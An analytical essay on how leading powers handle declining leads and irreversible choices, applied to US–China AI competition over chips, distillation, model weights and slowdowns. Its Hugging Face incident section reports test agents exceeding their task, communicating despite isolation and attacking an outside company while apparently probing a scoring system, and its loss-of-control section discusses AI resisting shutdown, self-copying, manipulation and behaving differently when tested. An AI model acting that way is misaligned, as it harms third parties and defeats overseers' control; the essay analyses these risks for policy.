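Powers that declined faster retrenched more. Over five years, declining powers increased military spending by 2.2% on average, compared with 8.4% for other great powers, and were 26% less likely to start a dispute with another state.

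Retrenchment was common and seldom led quickly to war, but the evidence that it helps a power recover is weak. Of the 15 powers that retrenched, six regained their rank and nine did not. None of the three powers that did not retrench recovered, but there would be a 27% chance of that result even if retrenchment had no effect on which six of the 18 powers recovered. Retrenchment is also broader than accommodation, because a government can cut its army without conceding anything to a rival.

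In *Twilight of the Titans* (2018), MacDonald and Parent revised the count to 16 cases and added six detailed histories of Britain, France and Russia. In *Decline or Renewal?* (2019), the historian Philip Zelikow accepted their general argument but criticised their reliance on economic output. He pointed out that, by their method, neither China after the Great Leap Forward, when tens of millions of people starved, nor the United States in the 1970s was in decline. A critique in Defense One (2018) objected that giving every case equal weight is misleading, because falling from first place matters far more than falling from fourth to fifth. The United States has been first for almost the whole period, so nearly all of the cases concern lower ranks and provide little evidence about what happens to a dominant power.

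David Edelstein, another political scientist, studied why established powers often cooperate with rivals that may later threaten them. He describes a "now-or-later" dilemma (Edelstein 2017). Containing a rising power requires sacrifices now, while the danger is distant and may never materialise, so leaders who care most about the next few years put off acting. The rising power also has reason to wait, because it will be stronger later. In the 1920s, for example, Britain was preoccupied with its economy and Germany postponed its efforts to overturn the peace settlement, so the two cooperated more than expected.

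In *Over the Horizon*, Edelstein examines how established powers dealt with four rising ones: Germany in the late nineteenth century, the United States around 1900, Germany between the wars, and the Soviet Union at the start of the Cold War, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. He finds that cooperation is more common than many theories predict and that the established power may later regret it. Four cases can show how leaders put off a decision, but not how often delay turns out to be a mistake. All four rising powers also became formidable, so the sample leaves out rivals whose rise stalled.

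Joshua Shifrinson's *Partnership or Predation?* (2020) examines the same relationship from the rising state's side. It argues that a rising state usually supports a declining power that can help it against another great power, and otherwise tries to weaken it further. How far the rising state goes depends on the declining power's military strength.

| | Declining power is militarily strong | Declining power is militarily weak |
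|---|---|---|
| Useful against another great power | Limited support | Strong support |
| Not useful | Cautious attempts to weaken it | Aggressive attempts to weaken it |

Shifrinson's main evidence comes from two declining powers, Britain and the Soviet Union. The United States supported Britain after 1945 because it wanted help against the Soviet Union. It put much more pressure on the Soviet Union in 1989 and 1990, once the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe had undermined the Soviet military position. *Rising titans, falling giants* also surveys declining powers from 1860 to 1913.

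If this pattern holds more widely, a power making concessions has to consider both how far ahead it is and whether its rival still needs it. In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States and China each wanted the other's help against the Soviet Union. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, China no longer had that reason to keep the United States strong, but the United States expanded its engagement with China anyway. This is an imperfect example of the pattern because the United States was not in decline in 1991.

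### Hindsight and slow errors

People usually judge these policies by how they ended, and often name them accordingly. Historians call Britain's concessions to the United States the Great Rapprochement, while its concessions to Germany made "appeasement" an insult. DiMuccio (1998), in *Review Essay*, found that most politicians and journalists, and many prominent scholars, based their view of appeasement on the failure of the 1930s and ignored more varied research. Jeffrey Record notes that American presidents repeatedly cited the same failure as a reason to use force. A list of famous appeasements will therefore contain too many disasters. Looking only at great powers that survived their concessions would understate the danger, because it leaves out states that did not last long enough to count.

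American trade policy towards Japan shows that judgments of a concession can change greatly over time. After the Second World War, the United States gave Japanese exporters generous access to its market while Japan kept much of its own closed. Zelikow recalls that a former American official declared in 1988 that the American century was over and that Japan was emerging as a superpower. The policy looked like a grave strategic error then, but hardly anyone remembers it as one now. Japan's economy reached about 70% of the size of America's in 1995, at market exchange rates, but is now about 14%. Its growth slowed mostly for domestic reasons, not because the United States corrected its policy. Japan was also an ally that relied on American protection.

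The Chinese case reveals a weakness in Waltz's claim that a strong state can wait until a threat is clear. In 2009 the American economy was still nearly three times the size of China's, but more than half of the proportional fall in that ratio between 2001 and 2021 had already happened. Friedberg gives several reasons why Washington was slow to react. After the attacks of September 2001 it was preoccupied with terrorism and two wars, while companies that profited from trade with China lobbied to keep it going. China's leaders announced in 2002 that they had two decades of "strategic opportunity", and they kept offering the prospect of cooperation on problems such as climate change.

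A lead of 8 to 1 made all of this easy to tolerate, because no single year's loss was alarming. Britain in 1936 was much closer in strength to its rival. According to Ripsman and Levy, its leaders noticed the shift as it happened, but by then they had few good options. The United States had many more options in 2001, but to use them in time, it would have had to decide in advance which Chinese actions, or how small an American lead, would make it change course.

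## Which errors can no lead absorb?

During two decades of growing trade with China, the United States had many chances to change course, and it can still recover part of what it lost. Other decisions give a leader only one chance. A lead protects against errors by giving the leader time and resources to make up the loss, so it protects much less against a loss that nothing could make up.

### The value of keeping a choice open

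In 1974 two separate papers showed that an irreversible choice involves a loss that an ordinary comparison of gains and losses leaves out. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers whether to develop a wild area now or later. Leaving the area alone this year lets people choose either option next year, when they will know more about what each is worth, whereas developing it permanently rules out preservation. Arrow and Fisher showed that even someone indifferent to risk should count the loss of that option against development.

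Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* identified a related mistake. People often decide as if the average of the possible outcomes were certain, and Henry showed that this makes them choose irreversible options too often. Both papers concluded that irreversible choices can be justified, but only by a larger expected benefit.

Suppose a leader is considering a step it cannot undo, with a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 1,000. Acting now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 on average. If the leader waits until it knows which outcome it would get, it loses 15 by waiting but can avoid the step if it would turn out badly. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 100 − 15 = 75 on average.

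Waiting can be better even when acting now looks worthwhile. If the chance of disaster were 5%, acting now would be worth 95 − 50 = 45, so an adviser who asked only whether the step was worth taking would approve it. But waiting would be worth 95 − 15 = 80, so following that advice would leave the leader 35 worse off.

The answer changes if the leader can undo the step. Suppose the chance of a bad outcome is 10% again, but the leader could reverse it after losing only 50. Acting now would be worth 90 − 5 = 85, which is more than the 75 from waiting. When an error is recoverable, it is often better to act and fix the problem later than to wait.

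In a race, waiting has a further cost. Suppose there is a probability *r* that a rival wins while the leader waits, which leaves the leader with a loss of *L*. In the original example, waiting is then worth

75 × (1 − *r*) − *L* × *r*.

This is better than acting now, which is worth −10, as long as *r* is below 85 ÷ (75 + *L*).

| Loss from losing the race (*L*) | Waiting is better if *r* is below |
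|---|---|
| 200 | 31% |
| 500 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 1.7% |

A larger lead lowers *r*, because a rival is less likely to catch up during the wait, but it does not change the 10% chance of disaster or the loss of 1,000. A leader that takes the step at once because its large lead makes it confident faces the same gamble as one that is barely ahead, so a lead helps only if the leader uses it to wait.

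A reckless rival weakens the case for waiting. If the rival would take the same step as soon as it got ahead, and any disaster would also harm the leader, losing the race adds 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 to the leader's expected loss. For *L* = 200, this lowers the threshold from 31% to 23%.

The example also assumes that the leader learns something by waiting. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

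### Taking the same risk repeatedly

A risk that seems acceptable once can become very dangerous when a leader keeps taking it. If each attempt carries a 5% chance of ruin, a leader has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of surviving ten attempts, however large its lead.

| Risk of ruin each time | Chance of surviving 10 times | 20 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
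| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

If losses are instead recoverable, and each attempt carries a 5% chance of losing a tenth of the leader's remaining lead, the leader will still have about 95% of its original lead on average after ten attempts. Even if it loses a tenth all ten times, it keeps about 35%.

These calculations treat each attempt as a separate risk. If the danger came from a single hidden flaw that would cause failure on the first attempt or never, surviving that attempt would mean the later ones were safe. AI development probably falls between these two cases. Developers reuse many methods, so they learn something about the next model from experience with the current one, but each new model is more capable and may behave in ways they have not seen. The leader usually reaches each new level of capability first, so it takes these risks without having seen how they turned out for anyone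 else.

### What an AI leader could take back

Most choices in AI are partly reversible. A government or company can usually stop doing something, but some of the effects will remain.

| Choice or event | What the leader can still stop | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|
| Selling chips | Further sales | Chips already delivered and models trained on them |
| Selling chipmaking equipment | Further sales, spare parts and maintenance | The machines and what engineers learn from using them |
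| Giving access to a model | Access, almost at once | Outputs that users have already collected |
| Publishing a model's weights | Publication of later models | Every copy already downloaded |
| Theft of weights or research secrets | Some further thefts | The copies and the knowledge |
| Sharing safety research and incident reports | Further sharing | Whatever the rival has learned |
| Training models more slowly | The slowdown | The time that has passed |
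| Losing control of an AI system | Possibly nothing | Possibly everything |

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who has a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

A permanent loss is serious if the leader's position in the contest does not recover. The United States recovered after the Vietnam War without regaining South Vietnam. Similarly, a leading AI developer can permanently give away an old model and soon build a much better one.

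### Chips and chipmaking equipment

For years, American policy on advanced chips left room for error. Under what officials called a "sliding scale", the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors and let them buy older technology. If it allowed a sale it later regretted, American companies could rebuild the lead with their next generation of chips.

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that this approach no longer suited the times. He argued that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips because other technologies depend so heavily on them. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment needed to make them.

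Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, then made weaker versions for China. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export one of them, the H20. The administration agreed to issue licences that summer in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the January 2026 rule capped sales to China at half the number shipped to American customers. It also required independent testing in the United States, where the chips would face a 25% tariff on their way to China. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, so the policy was close to the old sliding scale.

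The Commerce Department approved sales of nearly 880,000 chips, including AMD chips similar to Nvidia's, according to congressional records described in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. More than 30% were for companies that have appeared on a Pentagon list of firms linked to the Chinese military, although some of these companies were not on the list at the time of approval. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 chips and received permission for 75,000.

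Few of these chips reached mainland China. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the American official in charge of export controls told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. China let in the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October, then said in November that it had stopped shipping them. *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* (Republic World) reports that about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

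So far, the United States has avoided most of the consequences of this concession, mainly because China restricted the imports. This outcome is therefore weak evidence that the policy left a safe margin for error. If China had admitted all 880,000 chips, the United States could have stopped further sales but not recovered those chips.

On 19 November the Commerce Department also tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting American chips in data centres abroad, which export law had not covered. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that these rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that provide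 significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies now need a licence to receive these chips. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need one too.

Renting out chips is easier to reverse than selling them, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer but a seller cannot switch off a delivered chip. Congress is considering a location-tracking requirement, which would make diverted chips easier to find but would not return them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told two House committees on 1 December that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of export rules, according to a Democratic congressman quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Huang had previously denied this.

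Withdrawing a concession can also damage relations. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new chip rules were one of several strains on the truce between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping.

Selling a rival chipmaking equipment has longer-lasting effects than selling it chips. In a hypothetical example, 100 chips that each run for five years provide 500 chip-years of computing. A machine that makes 100 such chips a year for ten years provides 5,000. Engineers also learn from running the machine, and some of that knowledge helps them build the next one. A sale of chips gives the rival a single gain, while a sale of equipment can also raise its growth rate.

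Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China's lack of advanced chipmaking equipment was especially hard to overcome (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). He pointed to extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and export restrictions prevent China from buying them. China has many older machines, but they still need foreign parts and maintenance. One bill before Congress would press American allies to stop servicing them, so even a past sale of equipment can be partly corrected.

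### Dependence or lasting gains?

Huang has argued for years that selling chips to China helps the United States. He says Chinese companies that build their AI on Nvidia's products will depend on American technology, while those that can't buy them will have to support Chinese chipmakers, who will improve. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) notes that Nvidia has a financial interest in this market, which Huang has valued at $50 billion, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* is critical of Nvidia and still calls this the strongest argument against a ban, because a ban would give Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, a protected home market.

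Anthropic takes the opposite view, though it also has a commercial interest because it competes with Chinese developers. Chhabra argued that sales would give China time to fix the weaknesses in its own chip industry. He compared this with 5G mobile networks, where he said foreign technology filled China's gaps until its companies were strong enough to push out their competitors. He predicted that people would come to see loosening the controls as a mistake as serious as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. Scholars still disagree about whether China's admission was a mistake, so the comparison is weaker than he intended.

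Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out that China launched its largest programmes to develop a chip industry years before the American controls. It cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient.

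These points weaken Huang's claim that controls have helped Chinese chipmakers catch up, but they do not show that those chipmakers would have grown just as fast if their customers could have bought freely from Nvidia. Beijing apparently thinks they would have grown more slowly, because it restricts H200 imports to steer companies towards Chinese chips. Its restrictions support Huang's view that imports would hurt Huawei. But they undermine his hope of making China dependent, since Beijing can let in enough chips to fill a shortage and then stop imports before its companies come to rely on them.

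The two sides also focus on different periods. A protected market would help Huawei most over a decade or more, while H200 chips would help Chinese AI developers within months. Anthropic expects AI powerful enough to transform economies and militaries by 2028. If it's right, the chips China receives now matter most, because any dependence on Nvidia would come too late to matter much. If the contest lasts for decades, a stronger Huawei could harm the United States more than the chips would. Anthropic says the competition has no finish line, which makes it harder for the company to dismiss this possibility.

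### Access to models

A company can cut off access to a model much faster than a government can undo a chip sale. Most of the best American models run on computers their developers control, and users reach them over the internet. But users keep the answers they have received, and a competitor can train its own model on them. Most leading American developers forbid this practice, called *distillation*, when the aim is to build a competing model.

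The scale has grown quickly. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, Anthropic reported in February 2026 about 16 million exchanges between its models and accounts it linked to Chinese AI companies, 13 million of them from the developer MiniMax. In September it reported a single campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, aimed mainly at software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic says Chinese developers have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions.

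American developers have responded by using software to detect suspicious requests and by hiding their models' full reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says testers' success rate in recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. These are the companies' own figures, and the two measure different things.

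A 90% reduction applied evenly to a campaign of 151 million exchanges would still leave about 15 million, nearly as many as in the whole February disclosure. A 99% reduction would leave 1.5 million.

Distillers can also adapt. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Anthropic's Claude models through computers outside China, and some resellers sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from only a question, its answer and a short summary. When a model writes software, the user necessarily sees the code and much of what the model did to produce it. A competitor can test whether the code works and train on it without seeing the hidden reasoning.

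A developer that keeps improving its models can mostly recover from this loss, because old answers become less useful as better models appear and a competitor has to keep collecting new ones. The competitor still benefits substantially. One estimate puts the gain for Chinese developers at roughly half a year of progress, and distillation can keep a leader from turning a large advantage in computing power into an equally large lead in capability.

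### Weights and research secrets

Publishing weights is one of the least reversible things an AI developer can do. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, its language model. Within about a week someone posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people had already downloaded and shared them.

The leader's competitive loss from a published model shrinks as newer models surpass it, but the danger from misuse may not shrink in the same way. Anthropic points out that anyone who has a model's weights can remove the safeguards built into it. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon could still do so after better models appeared. Its developer could not withdraw it, though governments could sometimes reduce the danger with better defences.

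Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed a US licensing requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced models. The Biden administration had introduced the requirement in January 2025, and it did not cover openly published weights. The Trump administration had already said that it would not enforce the requirement. A later government could restore the requirement in a few months but could not recover any weights that had left the country in the meantime.

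A thief who steals weights gets a finished model without paying for its training. The thief still needs computing power to run it, so a country short of chips would gain less from the theft. The model will also become outdated, probably within a year or two at the current pace. A stolen research method can be worth more because the thief can use it to improve every later model, which makes the theft similar to a concession that raises a rival's growth rate. But methods also spread through published papers and employees who change jobs, so the victim might have lost its advantage soon anyway.

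In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the chips and data centres Google uses for AI. Prosecutors said he was secretly working with two Chinese companies at the time. A court can punish an employee for such a theft, but it cannot take the knowledge back from anyone who has read the files.

Security is therefore closer to the waiting example than to an ordinary business decision. A developer that trains a very capable model before it can protect the weights risks a loss it cannot reverse. Waiting to improve security would use up some of its lead, but a large lead would make the delay less risky.

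### Shared safety research

A leader also can't take back safety research that it has shared, but it may have little reason to want to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that no country benefits if its rival loses control of a highly capable AI system. The paper compares this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. This made Americans safer too, because the Soviet Union became better able to prevent an accidental or unauthorised launch.

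Sharing research could benefit even a selfish leader. In the waiting example, a rival that took the same dangerous step as soon as it got ahead would add 100 to the leader's expected loss from losing the race. If shared research halved the rival's chance of disaster, the added loss would fall to 50.

Some safety research also makes models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that people prefer. Researchers developed much of this method to make AI follow human intentions, and it then helped turn language models into successful commercial products. A leader that shares such a method gives its rival some capability as well as safety.

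Accident reports are usually easier to share safely. A company can describe how an AI system escaped its restrictions without explaining how to train a better system, although it may have to leave out details that would help attackers. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the American and Chinese governments agreed at earlier meetings in 2026 to improve communication about AI risks. The United States would usually lose little if China learned from American reports and gave nothing back, so sharing them is a good way to start testing whether China will reciprocate.

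### A slower training schedule

A developer that slows its training can easily reverse that decision, but it can make up the lost time only by later advancing faster than its rivals. If a rival gains a decisive advantage in the meantime, the loss becomes permanent.

Slowing down is the closest real-world equivalent to waiting in the earlier calculation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a similar argument in 2024 to recommend that the United States race ahead of China. He wrote that a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" some of it when it needed more time for safety. A large lead would lower *r*.

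Rendall and colleagues object that a lead does not guarantee that anyone will use it to improve safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that the American government would consider safety important, but they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about it. Racing to build the lead could also use up the time that researchers need, or prompt China to race when it otherwise would not. Their objection is strongest if the United States has to take serious risks to get a lead, and weaker if it already has one, because it could then start using it at once.

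### The Hugging Face incident

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of actions on a computer with little human help. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. The agents were being tested on their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

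METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

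OpenAI and Hugging Face contained the damage. Amodei says the economic harm was minimal and nobody was hurt. In that sense the error was recoverable, and developers could study what went wrong and change their practices. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, paused some of their work that summer.

But OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended. A delay like that matters little if the agents have a narrow aim and have already stopped. It would matter much more if they were still spreading to other computers and trying to hide.

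Amodei thinks that a more capable group of agents with similar tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet through a persistent botnet, a network of computers that an attacker controls without their owners' permission. He estimates the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects the danger to keep growing if developers do not improve their safeguards. He leads Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he acknowledges that his own company has had similar, less serious incidents.

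The damage in Amodei's scenario would be enormous but not necessarily irreversible. A loss of $300 billion is about 1% of annual US GDP. Police and security companies have broken up large botnets before. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries seized control of the servers behind Emotet, one of the largest criminal botnets, although it returned that November. Police could arrest some of the people who ran Emotet. A botnet run by AI agents that could copy themselves and change tactics quickly might be much harder to remove, but nobody knows how much harder.

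### Loss of control

Rendall and colleagues argue that recovery would become impossible once an AI system reached superintelligence, meaning it was far more capable than any human, because people could no longer stop it. Such a system would have reason to prevent people from switching it off, since being switched off would keep it from achieving almost any goal it had. It could spread copies of itself, persuade people to help it or threaten critical systems.

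James Fearon, whose bargaining model appeared earlier, questions whether the danger can be assessed this way. He asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by assumption, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. They also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who thought it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large risk to human survival or that they pose none.

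The Hugging Face incident supports only part of the argument. It is good evidence that a loss of control can begin, because agents ignored the limits of their task, worked together and attacked outsiders without instructions. But OpenAI was able to contain them, so the incident did not show that agents could resist a determined effort to stop them, and it is weak evidence about whether people could recover from a much more serious loss of control.

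If Rendall and colleagues are right, a lead would give no protection once the leading country permanently lost control of its most capable AI systems. A leader that sells too many chips can still use its companies, researchers and computers to recover, but it may not be able to use any of these after losing control of its systems. Its rival would not necessarily win, since the same systems could threaten both countries.

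A developer would have to find the problem beforehand, but its tests may not be reliable. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced models can often detect testing and sometimes change their behaviour in response. In the waiting example, suppose tests catch only 80% of the cases that would end in disaster. The average value of waiting then falls from 75 to 55, and for *L* = 1,000 the highest acceptable risk of losing the race falls from 8% to 6%. A leader that waited would still face a 2% chance of disaster each time, or about 18% over ten such decisions.

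## Could the United States slow its AI development and stay ahead of China?

A country that slows its AI development to create better tests gives its rivals a chance to catch up. The United States is ahead of China, so it could give up part of its lead to do this. How much it could safely give up depends on the size of the lead, but even more on how fast Chinese developers would advance if American companies gave them less to copy.

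### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most recent estimates put the American lead over China at three to nine months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single index of capability. Since 2023, every leading model on the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch dates models by their public release. The newsletter ChinaTalk argues that this understates the lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months for this, which would make the lead about nine months.

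The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller gap in cybersecurity skills. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, leading Chinese models performed about as well as American ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute looked only at Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, and the gap in one skill can be smaller than in most others. According to a Washington Post article carried by The Nightly, the lead in cybersecurity gives governments and companies time to strengthen their defences before models capable of sophisticated attacks become widespread.

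The gap sounds much smaller in Stanford University's AI Index, which put it at 2.7% in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). This figure appears to come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's best model had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower rating. Arena's ratings work like those in chess, so a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing how often people would be predicted to prefer each model.

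Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's coding list soon after its release in July 2026 and ranked third in the world on a broader index by the firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth on that index, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, part of this movement comes from the timing of releases. If an American company releases a better model every January and July, and a Chinese company matches each one exactly six months later, the Chinese company will seem six months behind on 1 July, when it has just matched the January model. By late December it will seem almost a year behind, because its best model is still only as good as that January model, even though neither company has changed pace.

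The newest reports suggest that the gap is widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate that puts the gap at three to six months for models with published weights, and says that tighter limits on chip rental and distillation could widen it to nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best American model now scores 65 and the best Chinese one 47, though a recent change in the firm's method accounts for some of the difference.

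### From computing power to months

Estimates of the American lead in compute vary far more than estimates of the lead in models, mainly because they count different things. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, Forethought, 2026) estimates that the United States has about 9 times as much compute as China, but that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

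Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, the Institute for Progress estimated that a 16-fold compute advantage should put the United States about 13 months ahead of China. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. The institute also estimated that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. That equals two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that Epoch measures.

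The estimate for distillation draws partly on experiments by DeepSeek. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes one in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its most powerful one. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that distillation can work very well, but DeepSeek had full access to the model it was copying, because it was its own. A company trying to match the best American model can use only the answers it manages to collect.

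The close match with Epoch's figure is also weaker support than it seems, because it depends on which compute ratio matters.

| What the ratio compares | United States to China | Lead implied at 3.25 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company in each country | 3.5 to 1 | 6 months |
| All AI compute in each country | 9 to 1 | 10 months |
| Compute available to the top developers | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
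| AI computing power each country makes | 50 to 1 | 18 months |

If a single company's compute determines how good its best model is, the top row accounts for nearly all of the seven months, leaving almost nothing for distillation to explain. It is also uncertain how much time a compute advantage is worth. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) equated a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years. At the Institute's rate, it would be about 11 months.

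Other researchers disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on American models. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to the Institute's result. ChinaTalk considers 6.5 months slightly too low and prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind. Chinese companies can also wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice tasks for perhaps a tenth of the price, learn from published research, or benefit from stolen secrets.

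Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, strongly disagrees. He accepts that answers from American models give Chinese developers an efficient way to start training a model to reason, but says this is far from the main source of their progress. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also finds that distillation doesn't fully explain how good Chinese models have become. Chinese researchers have developed important methods of their own, especially for using chips efficiently. ChinaTalk replies that American developers can adopt those methods too, and that companies with more compute can run more experiments and should find more improvements.

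### What would happen to the gap if the United States slowed down?

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that today's gap matters less than the gap that would exist during a slowdown. They divide Chinese capabilities into what comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and what comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and other channels. Slower American progress would reduce some of the second kind.

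Copying can bring a Chinese model level with an existing American one but cannot by itself take it further. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet's paraphrase, he told them that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make overtaking difficult.

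If the Institute for Progress is right, Chinese developers would need about 13 months of their own progress to overtake American developers who had stopped advancing. If distillation makes no difference, they would need only the seven months that Epoch measures. The table assumes that China continues at its recent pace.

| | American progress stops | American progress at half speed | American progress at three-quarter speed |
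|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation makes no difference | 7 months until China overtakes | 14 months | 28 months |
| The Institute's estimate is right | 13 months | 26 months | 52 months |

Even in the top row, the United States could run at half speed for 14 months before losing first place. It would make seven months' worth of progress in that time, so the slowdown would gain only seven extra months for safety research, less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger. If the Institute's estimate is right, the slowdown would gain 13 months. The table probably becomes less reliable over longer periods. Chinese developers who could no longer rely on new American models would have more reason to do original research, and AI systems that speed up research could make both countries' recent pace a poor guide to their future pace.

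### Limits on compute and delays before release

In December 2026, ChinaTalk examined two ways the United States might slow down. One would limit what companies can use to build models, for example by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk concluded that such limits would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

Its main reason is that each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one. On the Institute's figures, halving American compute would reduce the ratio from 16:1 to 8:1. The United States would lose one of its four doublings, or about 3 months of its 13-month lead. Even a three-quarters cut would leave it with half its lead. China is also short of chips, so it could not easily expand its own training in response.

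The effect of limiting automated research on the American lead is harder to estimate in months. If AI systems could double the speed of American research, giving up that speedup might shrink the lead far more than a cut in compute would, especially if Chinese companies automated their own research. China's chip shortage would limit how many automated researchers it could run, but nobody has measured how much progress a given number of them would produce.

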